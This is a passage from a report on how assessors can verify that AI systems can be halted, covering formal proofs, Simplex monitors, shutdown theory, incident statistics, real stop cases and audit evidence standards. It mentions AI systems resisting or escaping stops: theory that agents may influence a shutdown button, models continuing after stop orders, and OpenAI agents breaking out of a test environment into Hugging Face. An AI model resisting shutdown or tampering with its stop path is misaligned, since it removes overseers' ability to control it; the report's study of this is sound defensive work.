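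A successful check is strong evidence about the logic of hold, authority and completeness, but it covers only what the engineer put in the model. A proof that ESTOP lasts until someone presses reset assumes that the channel receives the signal from the button, so the proof does not apply if the contact is welded. The proof also does not show that the installed program matches the model, or that anyone is on duty to press the button. An assessor should ask for the list of assumptions and match each one to another kind of evidence: an electrical test for the contact, a code review for the program, and a staffing record for the operator.

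### Switching to a simple controller

Nobody can write down all the states of a large neural network in this way, but engineers can instead prove properties of the system around it. In this arrangement, often called a Simplex architecture, the AI normally controls the machine, and a monitor switches control to a much simpler controller when the machine gets too close to a limit. Engineers have verified this simpler controller, which only has to bring the machine to a safe state.

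The warehouse robot must never roll off the edge of a loading dock. Its monitor measures the distance to the edge every 0.1 seconds. The robot travels at most 2 m/s, needs 0.3 seconds to react, and brakes at 1.0 m/s² on the worst floor in its risk assessment. Just after a measurement, it could travel for 0.1 seconds before the next one and 0.3 seconds more before braking. The monitor therefore has to take over while the distance to the edge is still at least

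2 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 2² / (2 × 1.0) = 2.8 m

If it switches at the calculated 2.8 m, which already allows for the possible delay, the robot stops in time whatever the AI was trying to do. The proof would still hold if the AI model were completely replaced, which makes this approach attractive for systems that change every few weeks.

Each number in the calculation is an assumption that could be wrong. If spilled oil reduces braking to 0.8 m/s², the robot needs 3.3 m to stop and goes over the edge. If nothing outside the AI limits the robot's speed, the AI could accelerate it at 1 m/s² during the 0.4 seconds before the brakes act, and the robot would need almost 3.8 m. The speed limiter is therefore part of the stop path, and the assessor has to test it too.

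The AI must also be unable to switch off the monitor, and the simple controller must be able to reach a safe state. A robot can stop on the floor, but a drone over a crowd has no equally simple place to stop, and the insulin pump's fallback has to keep working for hours. The proof is most valuable for the claims about time and independence in physical systems with a few measurable limits. It is much harder to apply to an agent that writes emails, because no sensor can measure how close a message is to causing harm.

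### What theory shows about agents and interruption

It may instead be possible to design an agent that never has a reason to interfere with its own halt. Two theoretical results show to what extent this might work.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied agents that learn from rewards. If staff stop the warehouse robot each time it approaches the ramp, it might learn that ramps waste time and avoid them. They call an agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions do not distort what it eventually learns to do. They proved that Q-learning, a common method, has this property under certain conditions, because it evaluates each step using the best action available next, not the action forced on the agent. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action actually taken, so it lacks the property, but a small change makes it safely interruptible.

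The result concerns what an agent learns over the long run. It assumes that interruption works, so it is not evidence that a particular stop button works.

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2025) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, never tries to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved three theorems suggesting that agents that act on preferences and meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. More patient agents will sacrifice more. The theorems apply to idealised agents, and it is unclear how closely today's language models resemble them, though experiments have found that some models continue after an order to stop.

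Neither result shows that a cooperative agent is impossible. Thornley presents the theorems partly as a guide to which conditions a designer might give up. But unlike a provider whose stop path lies outside the agent, one who relies on the agent's cooperation has to show that training gave the agent the right preferences and that they persist in untested situations.

The agent must also be unable to interfere with the stop path, because an agent with a reason to influence the button could do so before anyone presses it. An assessor can check this by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to edit the dashboard, change the manager's rights, delay the stop command and disable the monitor, all of which should fail.

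## Records of real stops and of failures to stop

In a real emergency stop, the actual operator halts the actual system at a moment nobody chose. Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent starts ordering surgical gloves by the pallet one Friday afternoon. The manager may be in a meeting, the dashboard may be slow, and a dozen orders may be half finished. Few assessors would think to include all of these conditions in a test. A real stop also removes most of the worry about evaluation awareness, because there is no test for the model to recognise.

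The same stop is poor evidence in other ways. Nobody set the load, and we learn little about a halt with forty helpers from an agent that had two running that Friday. Staff in a hurry to get supplies moving may have restarted the agent before anyone looked for leftover jobs. Often the only record is someone's email reporting that everything is fine again.

Selective reporting can make halts look more or less reliable than they are. Suppose operators halt a type of robot 1,000 times and 20 of the halts fail, a failure rate of 2%. Newspapers might cover ten of the failures and ten of the successes, so a reader would think half of all halts fail. The manufacturer might log all 980 successes but file 15 of the failures under "network outage", which would give a failure rate of about 0.5%.

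A documented failure to stop needs much less context to interpret. If a helper agent kept placing orders after one real halt, the stop path had a fault that day, regardless of how other halts went.

### What stopped the systems in 1,213 incidents

The largest study of real stops is the empirical part of Perez's article. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms that a nonprofit maintains. The May 2026 version lists 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, the models read a summary and up to eight reports. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213:

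| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private body withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system acted in real time | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

Nothing stopped the system in 80% of the incidents. In the rest, an institution usually stopped it. For example, in 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist posts, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Technical cutoffs, which come closest to the halt mechanisms that an assessor would test, account for 32 of the stops, or 13%.

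The 80% figure includes many incidents in which nobody tried to stop anything, so it is not a failure rate for stop buttons. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry trailer that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky, and the driver died. Perez's models correctly coded this as "no stop", but no halt mechanism had failed to respond to a command. Calculating a failure rate would require a count of attempted stops, which the database does not include.

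### Missing authority and missing technology

The models also judged whether a stop would have been possible. They found no incident in which it was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, either because no one had the legal authority to carry it out or require it, or because no one had built the technology. Authority was missing in 506 of these incidents and technology in 126, but the balance depends heavily on the type of harm:

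| Type of incident | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Any harm by an agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row overlaps with the other four. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, is an example of missing authority. People documented and litigated its errors for years, but neither the courts that heard the challenges nor anyone else halted it.

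For a tool like COMPAS, an assessor should probably spend more time on who may order a halt than on the button, whereas the machinery is the priority for a warehouse robot. The table gives less guidance on software agents because they were involved in only six of the 30 technology gaps among agentic systems, compared with 15 for vehicles and eight for robots. The "physical harm" category also covers more than moving machines. In 18 of its 51 technology gaps, the system was a chatbot or something similar, and the harm was mostly self-harm or the result of medical advice.

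The share of systems that were stopped rose with autonomy, from 18% of non-agentic systems to 23% of those that assist a human decision and 32% of agentic ones. Perez cannot say whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

### How far to trust the coding

The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Perez points out that kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here.

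Perez fixed the coding rules before the models began coding. He registered his procedure for settling disagreements before applying it to the whole set, although he had already reviewed the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents. The 80% figure is robust. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share without a stop was 83%, and settling the contested cases the other way raises the overall figure to about 86%. However, agreement between the models does not guarantee correct coding. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five.

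The finding about missing authority is less robust because it depends heavily on one coding rule. The rule attributed all harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, to missing authority, reasoning that there was no legal duty to remove the material. Someone could as easily blame the lack of technology that reliably detects it. Perez tested the rule's effect by reclassifying the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement, which lowered the authority share from 80% to 68%. But the rule appears in both models' explanations for 249 cases, and reclassifying all of those would lower the share to 41%. The result for physical harm hardly depends on the rule, so it is safer to rely on.

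What counts as a stop is also uncertain in borderline cases, and two cases that look much alike were classified differently. A shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one running into a small child, but this did not count as a stop because the harm was already over. Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and this counted as a stop.

Perez classes only two of the 1,213 incidents as resistance to a stop. In 2022 a robotaxi from the company Cruise pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither incident needs a strategic explanation. The car, for example, may have misread the situation. The low count is not very reassuring, because half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when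 few agents were in use, and the data end before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

### The unused button at Davis station

Single cases are more informative about the seven claims than the totals are, because Perez's coding does not record how long a stop took, what kept running or whether the system stayed stopped. In the escalator death at Davis station, the mechanism was apparently sound but the people were not ready.

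Even with video, the accounts of that morning differ. According to Atlanta Black Star's *'He Was Somebody'* (2026), the man fell at 4:58. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) reports that a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, before anyone had contacted the emergency services. But Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by called the emergency services after about 18 minutes, and that this call brought the transit staff. To find out how long each step took, an assessor would need the call log and the escalator's controller record.

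The claim of authority held, because the transit authority confirms that anyone may press the red buttons at the top and bottom. None of these accounts reports a fault in the stop itself, so nearly all of the 23 minutes passed because people did not use it. More than a dozen people walked past. At least two of them wanted to help, since they briefly pulled at the man, but they did not reach for the button. An inspector, whose shift had started at 4:45, was working through the station's opening checklist, so a staffing record would have shown the station as covered.

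In the second accident, that July, the rider just ahead of the victim hit the stop button, and the victim suffered a hand injury, according to WHDH's *new video shows escalator injury at davis square t station* (2026). In the February accident, people had been passing on a parallel staircase. Being close to the button may explain the quicker response in July as much as the transit authority's publicity campaign does. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026), which gives fire safety advice, recommends that riders note where the buttons are as they approach. This would help whether they were on the escalator or on a staircase beside it.

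Training does not eliminate failures to stop. Airline pilots are experts with direct control of the aircraft, and the rules require them to break off a landing and go around if their approach becomes unstable. They do so only about 3% of the time, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez. Aviation responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. A provider that relies on an operator's judgement to stop an AI system could similarly use an alarm with an explicit instruction to stop, rather than only displaying a reading.

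### Robotaxis that stopped in the wrong place

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the cars should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. That evening, so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and cars sat in traffic with their hazard lights on.

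Waiting for a person is a sensible fallback for one car, but it works badly when thousands of traffic signals fail together, because a small shortage of staff soon creates a long queue. If 25 requests arrive each minute and staff can answer only 20, 150 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the last car to join the queue will wait seven and a half minutes.

Stopping was therefore not a safe state for the fleet, even where it was safe for a single car. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might mean moving another first. Waymo told city officials that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a few instances. The fallback was also not independent, since it needed both remote staff and a connection to them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that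 the blackout knocked out cellular networks too.

Waymo then carried out a second, better halt. The company says requests began to surge at about 5 p.m. and it suspended rides at about 5:55. Smart Cities Dive quotes it as saying that it directed the cars to pull over and park so that they could return to their depots in waves. The shutdown was sequenced and had a sensible end state, but it came almost an hour after the first clear sign of trouble, which is a company-level weakness in human readiness. Service resumed the next day.

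Waymo also says that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but this figure doesn't give a success rate without the number of cars that stalled. The failure rate would be about 1% if 70 cars stalled and about 9% if 700 did. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that when officials pressed for that number and a timeline in January, Waymo's representative cited trade secrets and declined to add to what the company had already said. A provider may have good commercial reasons to keep such figures private, but an assessor should then give it no credit for the 7,000 crossings.

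Waymo's response, set out in *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), included an update that addresses one cause by giving the cars more information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. A car waiting in a jam is in a safe state only while its battery lasts. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), citing a local news site, reports that several more stalled in November when heavy rain flooded the city's streets. These two events had different causes from the December one, so they don't show that the December fix failed. But all three events affected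 many cars at once, and a test that halts one car on an ordinary day would have missed the problem each time.

In October 2023, another San Francisco robotaxi, operated by Cruise, failed on both safe state and hold. It stopped after a collision, then moved again with a pedestrian beneath it and dragged her. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually closed. A car should usually clear the lane after a crash, but it must first check that nobody is underneath. An assessor could test this by placing a dummy beneath a stationary vehicle, simulating the collision signal, and seeing whether the vehicle stays still.

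### Withdrawing two models from everyone

Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is most useful as evidence about restarting. The US government issued its order on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's public release, citing a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method. According to Perez, the government validated the fix before the staged restoration, which ended 19 days after the order. The case supports the hold claim, because the models returned only after there was evidence that the fault was gone.

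The authority behind the order is harder to judge, because the directive is unpublished and its legal basis is unstated. Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known. The halt still worked, so a stop can succeed even while people disagree about who was entitled to order it.

The halt was also much too broad, since the order concerned only foreign nationals. It cut off the cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers for whom the company had released Mythos 5. Perez does not report whether they had a substitute. A provider that can only stop service for all users at once has a strong reason to hesitate, so an assessor should ask what narrower stops exist.

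There is little evidence of how long the shutdown took. According to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, but Perez doesn't say when the last request went through. He also doesn't say what happened to customers' programs that were in the middle of a task, so the case is weak evidence about whether the shutdown was complete.

### A stop by the target

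A month later, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stopped OpenAI agents that had broken into it. Its security team detected the intrusion and ended it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

This halt was about as independent as a halt can be, since it needed no cooperation from the agents or from OpenAI. But it gave no assurance of completeness, because Hugging Face could expel the agents from its own systems but could not end them or find out what else they were doing. OpenAI could have ended them at the source, but it did not yet know that its agents were responsible. The practical lesson for providers is to give every agent an identity that outsiders can see and report, so that a victim can reach someone able to stop it.

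### What a record has to contain

In each of these cases some of the facts an assessor would need are missing or in dispute. A provider that wants credit for past stops has to keep better records, and some of them must come from sources that the AI system cannot alter. For the purchasing agent, they might look like this:

| Question about the halt | What to record | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
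| Who triggered it? | The person or automatic rule, and their right to do so | The login service |
| When, and in what conditions? | The time of the command, and the tasks and helpers then running | Network traffic and the staff rota |
| Which version was running? | Fingerprints of the program, model and settings | The release system |
| How long did it take? | The time of the last outside action, and the time at which each condition of the safe state was met | The supplier's order book and the mail server |
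| What kept running? | Each leftover job or working key, and when it ended | The cloud provider's process and billing records |
| How did it restart? | Who approved the restart, when, and on what evidence | Approval records |

Billing records help check a halt because a forgotten copy of an agent still costs money. If the hospital is charged for using three servers the day after a halt that supposedly shut them all down, something was still running.

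The time of the halt needs particular care because clocks can disagree. Suppose the manager clicks "stop" at 14:03:10 and the dashboard shows "stopped" two seconds later, but a helper agent sends one more order at 14:03:30. If the supplier's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the order book shows that order at 14:03:00, ten seconds before the click, and the record doesn't show the failure. The provider should keep the clocks synchronised, and the assessor should check them against each other before comparing any recorded times.

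A log can also end too early. If the logging program runs inside the agent's own process, a halt that kills the process also stops the logging. The last entry then reads "stop received", and the log is missing its most important part, the record of the safe state.

### The draft logging standard

A European standard may soon require part of this record. The draft logging standard prEN 18229-1, from a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, went out for enquiry in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. It would require an AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle, so that people can identify risky situations and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and help deployers monitor its operation.

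The draft's definition of an event suits halt mechanisms well. It covers a change of state or circumstances and, according to a note, an expected change that does not occur. If an agent carries on after a stop command, that would therefore count as an event, though it would not under a definition limited to changes that occur.

As the draft explains it, traceability under the AI Act means that an authority or provider must be able to work out from the logs whether the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. How much traceability a system needs depends on its hazards. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs for as long as it takes to identify the harm and attribute it. For the insulin system, this could mean keeping the record of a halt long after the patient has gone home.

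The contents list has headings for protecting the logs, continually reassessing which events to record, and events that bear on hazardous situations. No heading refers to halts, safe states or restarts. The clauses on hazardous situations may cover them, but an assessor would be wise to ask for each item in the table above by name. A log that records only the end of a process can satisfy a general duty to record events yet provide almost no evidence of whether the halt was safe.

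### Finding the stops that nobody recorded

A log in which every halt succeeded is weak evidence if the failures are missing from it. The assessor can look for them by comparing two lists kept by different people. Suppose the provider's log contains 40 halts over a year, the hospital's help desk has tickets for 20, and 15 appear in both. The log is missing a quarter of the halts that the help desk recorded. If the two lists are independent, the true total is about 40 × 20 / 15, or 53, so around eight halts appear in neither list.

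The two lists are probably not independent, because a halt whose failure nobody noticed is likely to be missing from both, so the estimate of 53 may well be too low. The five halts that only the help desk recorded deserve the closest look, because if four of them went badly, the provider's log probably omits failures.

Public sources will seldom supply missing records of stops or failures to stop. Perez notes that the European Union, California and New York have all created duties to report serious AI incidents, but none of them provides for publishing the reports. California will release only an anonymised annual summary. An assessor can still ask the provider for copies of everything it has filed, and treat a refusal as a reason for caution.

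An empty record is also ambiguous. The system may rarely need stopping, nobody may be watching, or, as Perez warns, a more capable system may confine itself to misconduct that it expects to go undetected. The number of times staff considered a halt and decided against it shows whether anyone was paying attention. Once the assessor has a sound count of real demands, the statistics for repeated test stops also apply to them, as long as the stop path has not changed since.

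### Drills

A drill falls between a witnessed test and a real demand to halt. In a scheduled exercise, the deployer's own staff halt the system, or rehearse halting it, and then restore it. A drill is less realistic than an emergency because they know that drills happen, but it involves the usual staff and workload. Someone records the result, and the deployer can hold a drill every month. Drills also produce a complete count of attempts, which records of real stops usually lack.

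The simplest kind is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an emergency without touching the system. If the purchasing manager and the IT department each assume that the other holds the password for the emergency command, an hour of discussion will reveal it. The discussion cannot show that the command works. To test that, staff have to halt the live agent, check the end state and carry on without it.

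Being able to keep working while an AI system is stopped matters most in places that people depend on. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a minimum level of service while an AI system is down, and finds no existing law that requires it. A hospital can test this ability in a morning by halting its purchasing agent at eight and ordering by telephone until noon. The test could reveal an important problem with little disruption, such as the suppliers' phone numbers being stored in the system that the clerks have just stopped.

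A series of drills can still make a halt mechanism look more reliable than it is. Suppose a warehouse schedules a drill every month for a year and cancels three because it is too busy. The other nine all took place in quieter weeks, so the record should list the cancelled drills and the reasons for cancelling them. Staff also improve with practice. If the same two operators take part every time, their results are little guide to how a colleague on the night shift would perform. Choosing both the date and the operator at random would remove most of these biases.

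A larger exercise could be based on the San Francisco blackout. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters afterwards that regulators should require some sort of proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. A company could replay that evening's requests to its remote staff at twice the rate, while its cars stay in their depots. Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for backup remote operations, which the company could test by disconnecting its main centre halfway through the exercise.

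Waymo has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers worldwide to deal with its cars, but that figure only measures attendance. The company could test whether the training works by parking a car across a fire station's exit during an agreed exercise and timing how long the crew needs to move it. One proposal before California's regulator would require robotaxi companies to join public agencies in tabletop exercises, and in road exercises when an agency asks for them. Companies would also have to tell local authorities, on request, how many times their cars had stopped, where and for how long. These data would show which situations the next exercise should rehearse.

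## What an assessor should accept in place of a witnessed test

Researchers disagree about whether an assessor needs to see a halt mechanism work. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's requirements into 66 verification activities. It classes each one as either a control, which checks procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. It classes all seven human oversight activities as controls, including manual override, which an assessor verifies by confirming that a person can take over "at any time during operation".

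There is a reasonable case for accepting a check of the design in place of a witnessed test. A design check can cover every moment when someone might want to step in, while a test shows only a single stop. Confirming that a mechanism exists also takes little effort, and different assessors will probably reach the same answer. This consistency matters to Buscemi and colleagues, who worry that companies and EU member states will turn the same legal duty into very different checks. They describe controls and tests as complementary and do not mean their list to be binding.

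Their example shows the weakness of confirming without testing. They applied the list to an AI system at the truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal networks. The entry for manual override records that engineers and operators can override the system's decisions during development, which doesn't show that anyone can do so in a truck on the road. The list includes a more useful activity, deliberately causing faults in a production-like environment, but it is listed under robustness, and the Scania results have no entry for it.

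### Checklists or tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check human oversight. A checklist would turn Article 14 into items such as "There is a stop button". An empirical test would have people oversee the system for a set time and measure whether they notice errors and intervene when they should.

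Langer and colleagues consider checklists efficient but warn that assessors who use them may assume compliance without finding out whether the oversight works. Tests can show whether it works, but they require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and their results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new test. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by testing when the checklist is inconclusive.

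That order is flawed for a stop button because the checklist only covers whether the button is present. It nearly always gives a clear answer, and a button that can't stop the system because its contact is welded would still get a clear yes. The checklist is more useful for deciding what to test.

The argument that testing takes too much staff time is also weaker for halts than for oversight in general. Testing whether forty operators rely too heavily on an AI system might take two hours each, or 80 staff hours, plus time to analyse the results. Five people could halt the hospital's purchasing agent and search for leftover jobs in an afternoon, or about 20 staff hours. Human readiness is the exception, because testing it requires studying people.

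Consistency is harder to achieve with tests than with checklists. Two assessors with a checklist would agree that the warehouse robot has a stop button, but if they tested it, one might pass it on a dry floor and the other fail it on a wet one. Their disagreement would reveal a real problem with the robot, and they could avoid disagreeing by testing on the same floor. A shared test protocol is therefore a better remedy than a checklist, which could lead both assessors to pass a robot that fails on a wet floor.

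In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) also think ticking off long lists of requirements is not enough for AI. They want the provider to write an assurance argument, their term for a safety case, that breaks the claim of safety into smaller claims and links each to evidence. An assessor could then examine the parts separately and avoid "cumbersome complete system testing". This organises substitute evidence well, but the assessor still has to decide which evidence to accept.

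### What auditors and certifiers accept

The British standard for financial auditors, FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020), advises that evidence an auditor obtains directly, such as by watching staff apply a control, is generally more reliable than evidence obtained by asking about it. Written evidence is generally better than oral evidence, and originals are better than copies. Asking questions alone is not normally enough to show that a control works.

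The FRC also recognises that watching a control covers only that moment and may change how people behave. An auditor can instead carry out the control independently, which the FRC calls reperformance. For a halt mechanism, the assessor might personally trigger some of the stops on a replica, so that the results don't all depend on a provider's engineer who knows to wait for the message queue to clear before clicking. The ordinary operator should still trigger the other stops.

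Evidence for one claim cannot replace evidence for another. In the FRC's example, an auditor who has established that a company's inventory exists still has to find out what it is worth. Likewise, evidence that a system stops quickly does not show that it stays stopped. More evidence does not necessarily make up for poor quality either. For example, an assessor learns little more from thirty screenshots of a dashboard that displays "stopped" than from one.

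The international version of this standard is under revision. IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final text.

Auditors of management systems use a simpler test, which is whether information is relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. *Audit evidence*, a page from the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces this definition of audit evidence from the 2018 edition of ISO 19011. A supplier's general assurance that its service is "fully interruptible" is relevant but not verifiable. The new edition, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), lists an evidence-based approach among its principles and expands the guidance on remote audits.

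Under ISO/IEC 17065, certifiers may sometimes rely on tests they did not see. Jacobs and colleagues report that European accreditation bodies prefer this standard for notified bodies that assess AI under the Act's Annex VII. Guidance from the American accreditation body ANAB, *Product Certification Accreditation Program*, lets a certifier use results from before the application if it is satisfied that whoever produced them meets the standard's requirements for outside evaluators. A person who took no part in the evaluation must then review the full results. An existing certificate is not enough without the information behind it. European Accreditation quotes a decision that a certifier may leave the whole evaluation to others and only review the results and decide whether to certify.

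Where one standard requires compliance with another, ANAB does not accept a supplier's declaration of conformity in place of evaluation results. An assessor of a halt mechanism could follow the same approach and accept last year's test by a competent laboratory, after checking that nothing on the stop path has changed since. The assessor would need the record of every run, not just the laboratory's certificate.

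Under *Annex VII* of the EU's AI Act, notified bodies may also require a provider to supply more evidence or carry out further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy them, they must carry out adequate tests themselves. Jacobs and colleagues explain that this rule also covers high-risk AI in products under Section A of Annex I. For an insulin pump in that category, the notified body could run the bench test itself.

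### How AI assessments compare

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, requires that human operators of AI systems be able to evaluate a model's outputs before relying on them and to intervene in actions the model starts, such as sending emails or changing records. Assessors examine the policy, the procedure, the implementation, any measurements of how well this control works, and how the organisation manages problems with it.

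HITRUST asks for a sample-based test of the implementation "where possible", which is more than a checklist would require. But its example is to review the application and confirm that operators can intervene. An assessor could reasonably believe they had followed that example either by cancelling ten emails just before they go out or by just looking at the "cancel" button. The requirement also sets no time limit and does not mention a safe state or restarting.

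In a report, the Frontier Model Forum, the association of companies that develop the most advanced models, describes outside assessment as an addition to developers' own work. The forum says an assessor can confirm a developer's results, challenge them with different methods, or contribute missing expertise. Confirming results may mean repeating tests on a near-identical version of the model with full documentation, which the forum acknowledges is often difficult to arrange. It also warns that documents describe a system's intended design, not how it operates.

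The forum's advice to concentrate on surprising, safety-critical or borderline results suits halt tests. If a provider has timed 3,000 halts against a limit of 2 seconds, an assessor would learn more from repeating the ones that took 1.9 seconds than the ones that took half a second. The forum also advises giving assessors only the minimum information they need. That advice comes from the companies under assessment, and it is less helpful because an assessor often cannot know which accounts and connections matter before seeing all of them.

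### Which evidence can support which claim

The table below is this report's own synthesis, not taken from any standard. "Sufficient" evidence can be the main support for a claim if a second kind of evidence backs it up. "Supporting" evidence can only back up other evidence. "Inadequate" evidence should not count towards the finding.

| Claim | Reduced live test | Replica test | Simulation | Design analysis | Operating records | Supplier's statement |
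|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Sufficient | Supporting | Inadequate | Supporting | Supporting | Inadequate |
| Time | Supporting | Sufficient | Sufficient if validated | Supporting | Supporting | Inadequate |
| Completeness | Supporting | Supporting | Inadequate | Supporting | Supporting | Supporting |
| Safe state | Supporting | Sufficient | Supporting | Supporting | Supporting | Inadequate |
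| Hold | Sufficient | Supporting | Supporting | Supporting | Supporting | Inadequate |
| Independence | Supporting | Sufficient | Supporting | Supporting | Supporting | Inadequate |
| Human readiness | Supporting | Supporting | Inadequate | Inadequate | Sufficient if complete | Inadequate |

A reduced live test uses the real accounts and restart settings, so even under a light load it can establish that the halt command has the authority it needs and that the system stays halted. Because the load is light, the test is weaker evidence of how long a halt takes, whether the system reaches a safe state and whether people are ready to respond. Halting one unit also leaves most of the system's work running, and few deployers will let testers break the AI component while people depend on it.

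Testers can break parts of a replica and double its load, so it is useful for assessing time, the safe state and independence. It is less reliable for authority and hold because its login and restart settings may differ from the live ones. A replica also lacks any connection its builders forgot, and its operators know they are not handling a real emergency.

Simulation is sufficient evidence of stopping time only after it has been validated against real stops. It can also support the claims about the safe state, hold and independence, but it has no real logins or people and includes only the jobs its makers put in.

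Design analysis can reveal problems with almost any of the claims, but it can't show whether an operator will be paying attention. Even a formal proof counts only as supporting evidence here, because the installed system may differ from the design.

Operating records are the best evidence of human readiness because real operators had to notice the problem without a prompt. The records must include the times when nobody pressed the button. They are weaker evidence for the other claims because the conditions were not controlled.

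A supplier's statement is useful only when it lists jobs that keep running after a customer disconnects. The supplier has little reason to invent such jobs, so the list is credible evidence that the halt is incomplete. A statement that nothing keeps running deserves much less trust.

No substitute is enough to show that a halt is complete, because none includes everything the live system might have started. An assessor can reduce the doubt by combining several kinds of evidence, but should still report the claim of completeness as only partly supported.

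### Conditions for accepting a substitute

An assessor should accept substitute evidence only if it meets five conditions:

1. **A written reason.** For each claim, the provider explains why even a smaller or later live test would not be possible.
2. **Two kinds of evidence that would not fail together.** The FRC notes that consistent evidence from different sources, or of a different nature, usually gives more assurance than each item does alone. The assessor has to check that the sources really are different, for example by asking whether the same engineer, log or drawing lies behind both.
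3. **Proof of the version.** The fingerprints of the tested software and settings match those in service. If they differ, the provider lists every difference and shows that none affects the halt.
4. **An expiry date and triggers for a new test.** The finding ends on a fixed date, ideally when a better test becomes possible, or earlier if the stop path changes.
5. **A finding that names what nobody observed.** A reader should be able to tell which conditions, units and connections the assessor never saw in a live halt.

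The second condition makes a large difference. Suppose a replica test and a design review each miss a serious fault one time in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But if half of each one's misses come from the same out-of-date network diagram, both will miss it just over five times in a hundred.

Measurements from daily use can also trigger a new test. Locherer and colleagues recommend using safety performance indicators to monitor whether an assurance argument still holds. In their example, a system that detects people raises a warning if it misses someone in more than a set number of successive frames, such as five. For a halt mechanism, a trigger might be any stop slower than the slowest one in the tests.

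The last two conditions have precedents. Certificates under Annex VII must identify the system and state any conditions for their validity, and the notified body must assess later changes that could affect compliance. The FRC allows auditors to use evidence from earlier audits only after checking whether anything relevant has changed.

### An example: ranking emergency calls

A regional ambulance centre with twelve consoles might use an AI system to rank waiting calls by urgency. The system's safe state is manual dispatch. Within 10 seconds of the shift supervisor clicking to halt the system, every console must list all waiting calls by the urgency codes the call-takers assigned. Systems like this fall under Annex III of the AI Act, in a field where the provider assesses its own compliance, so the assessor in this example works for the centre.

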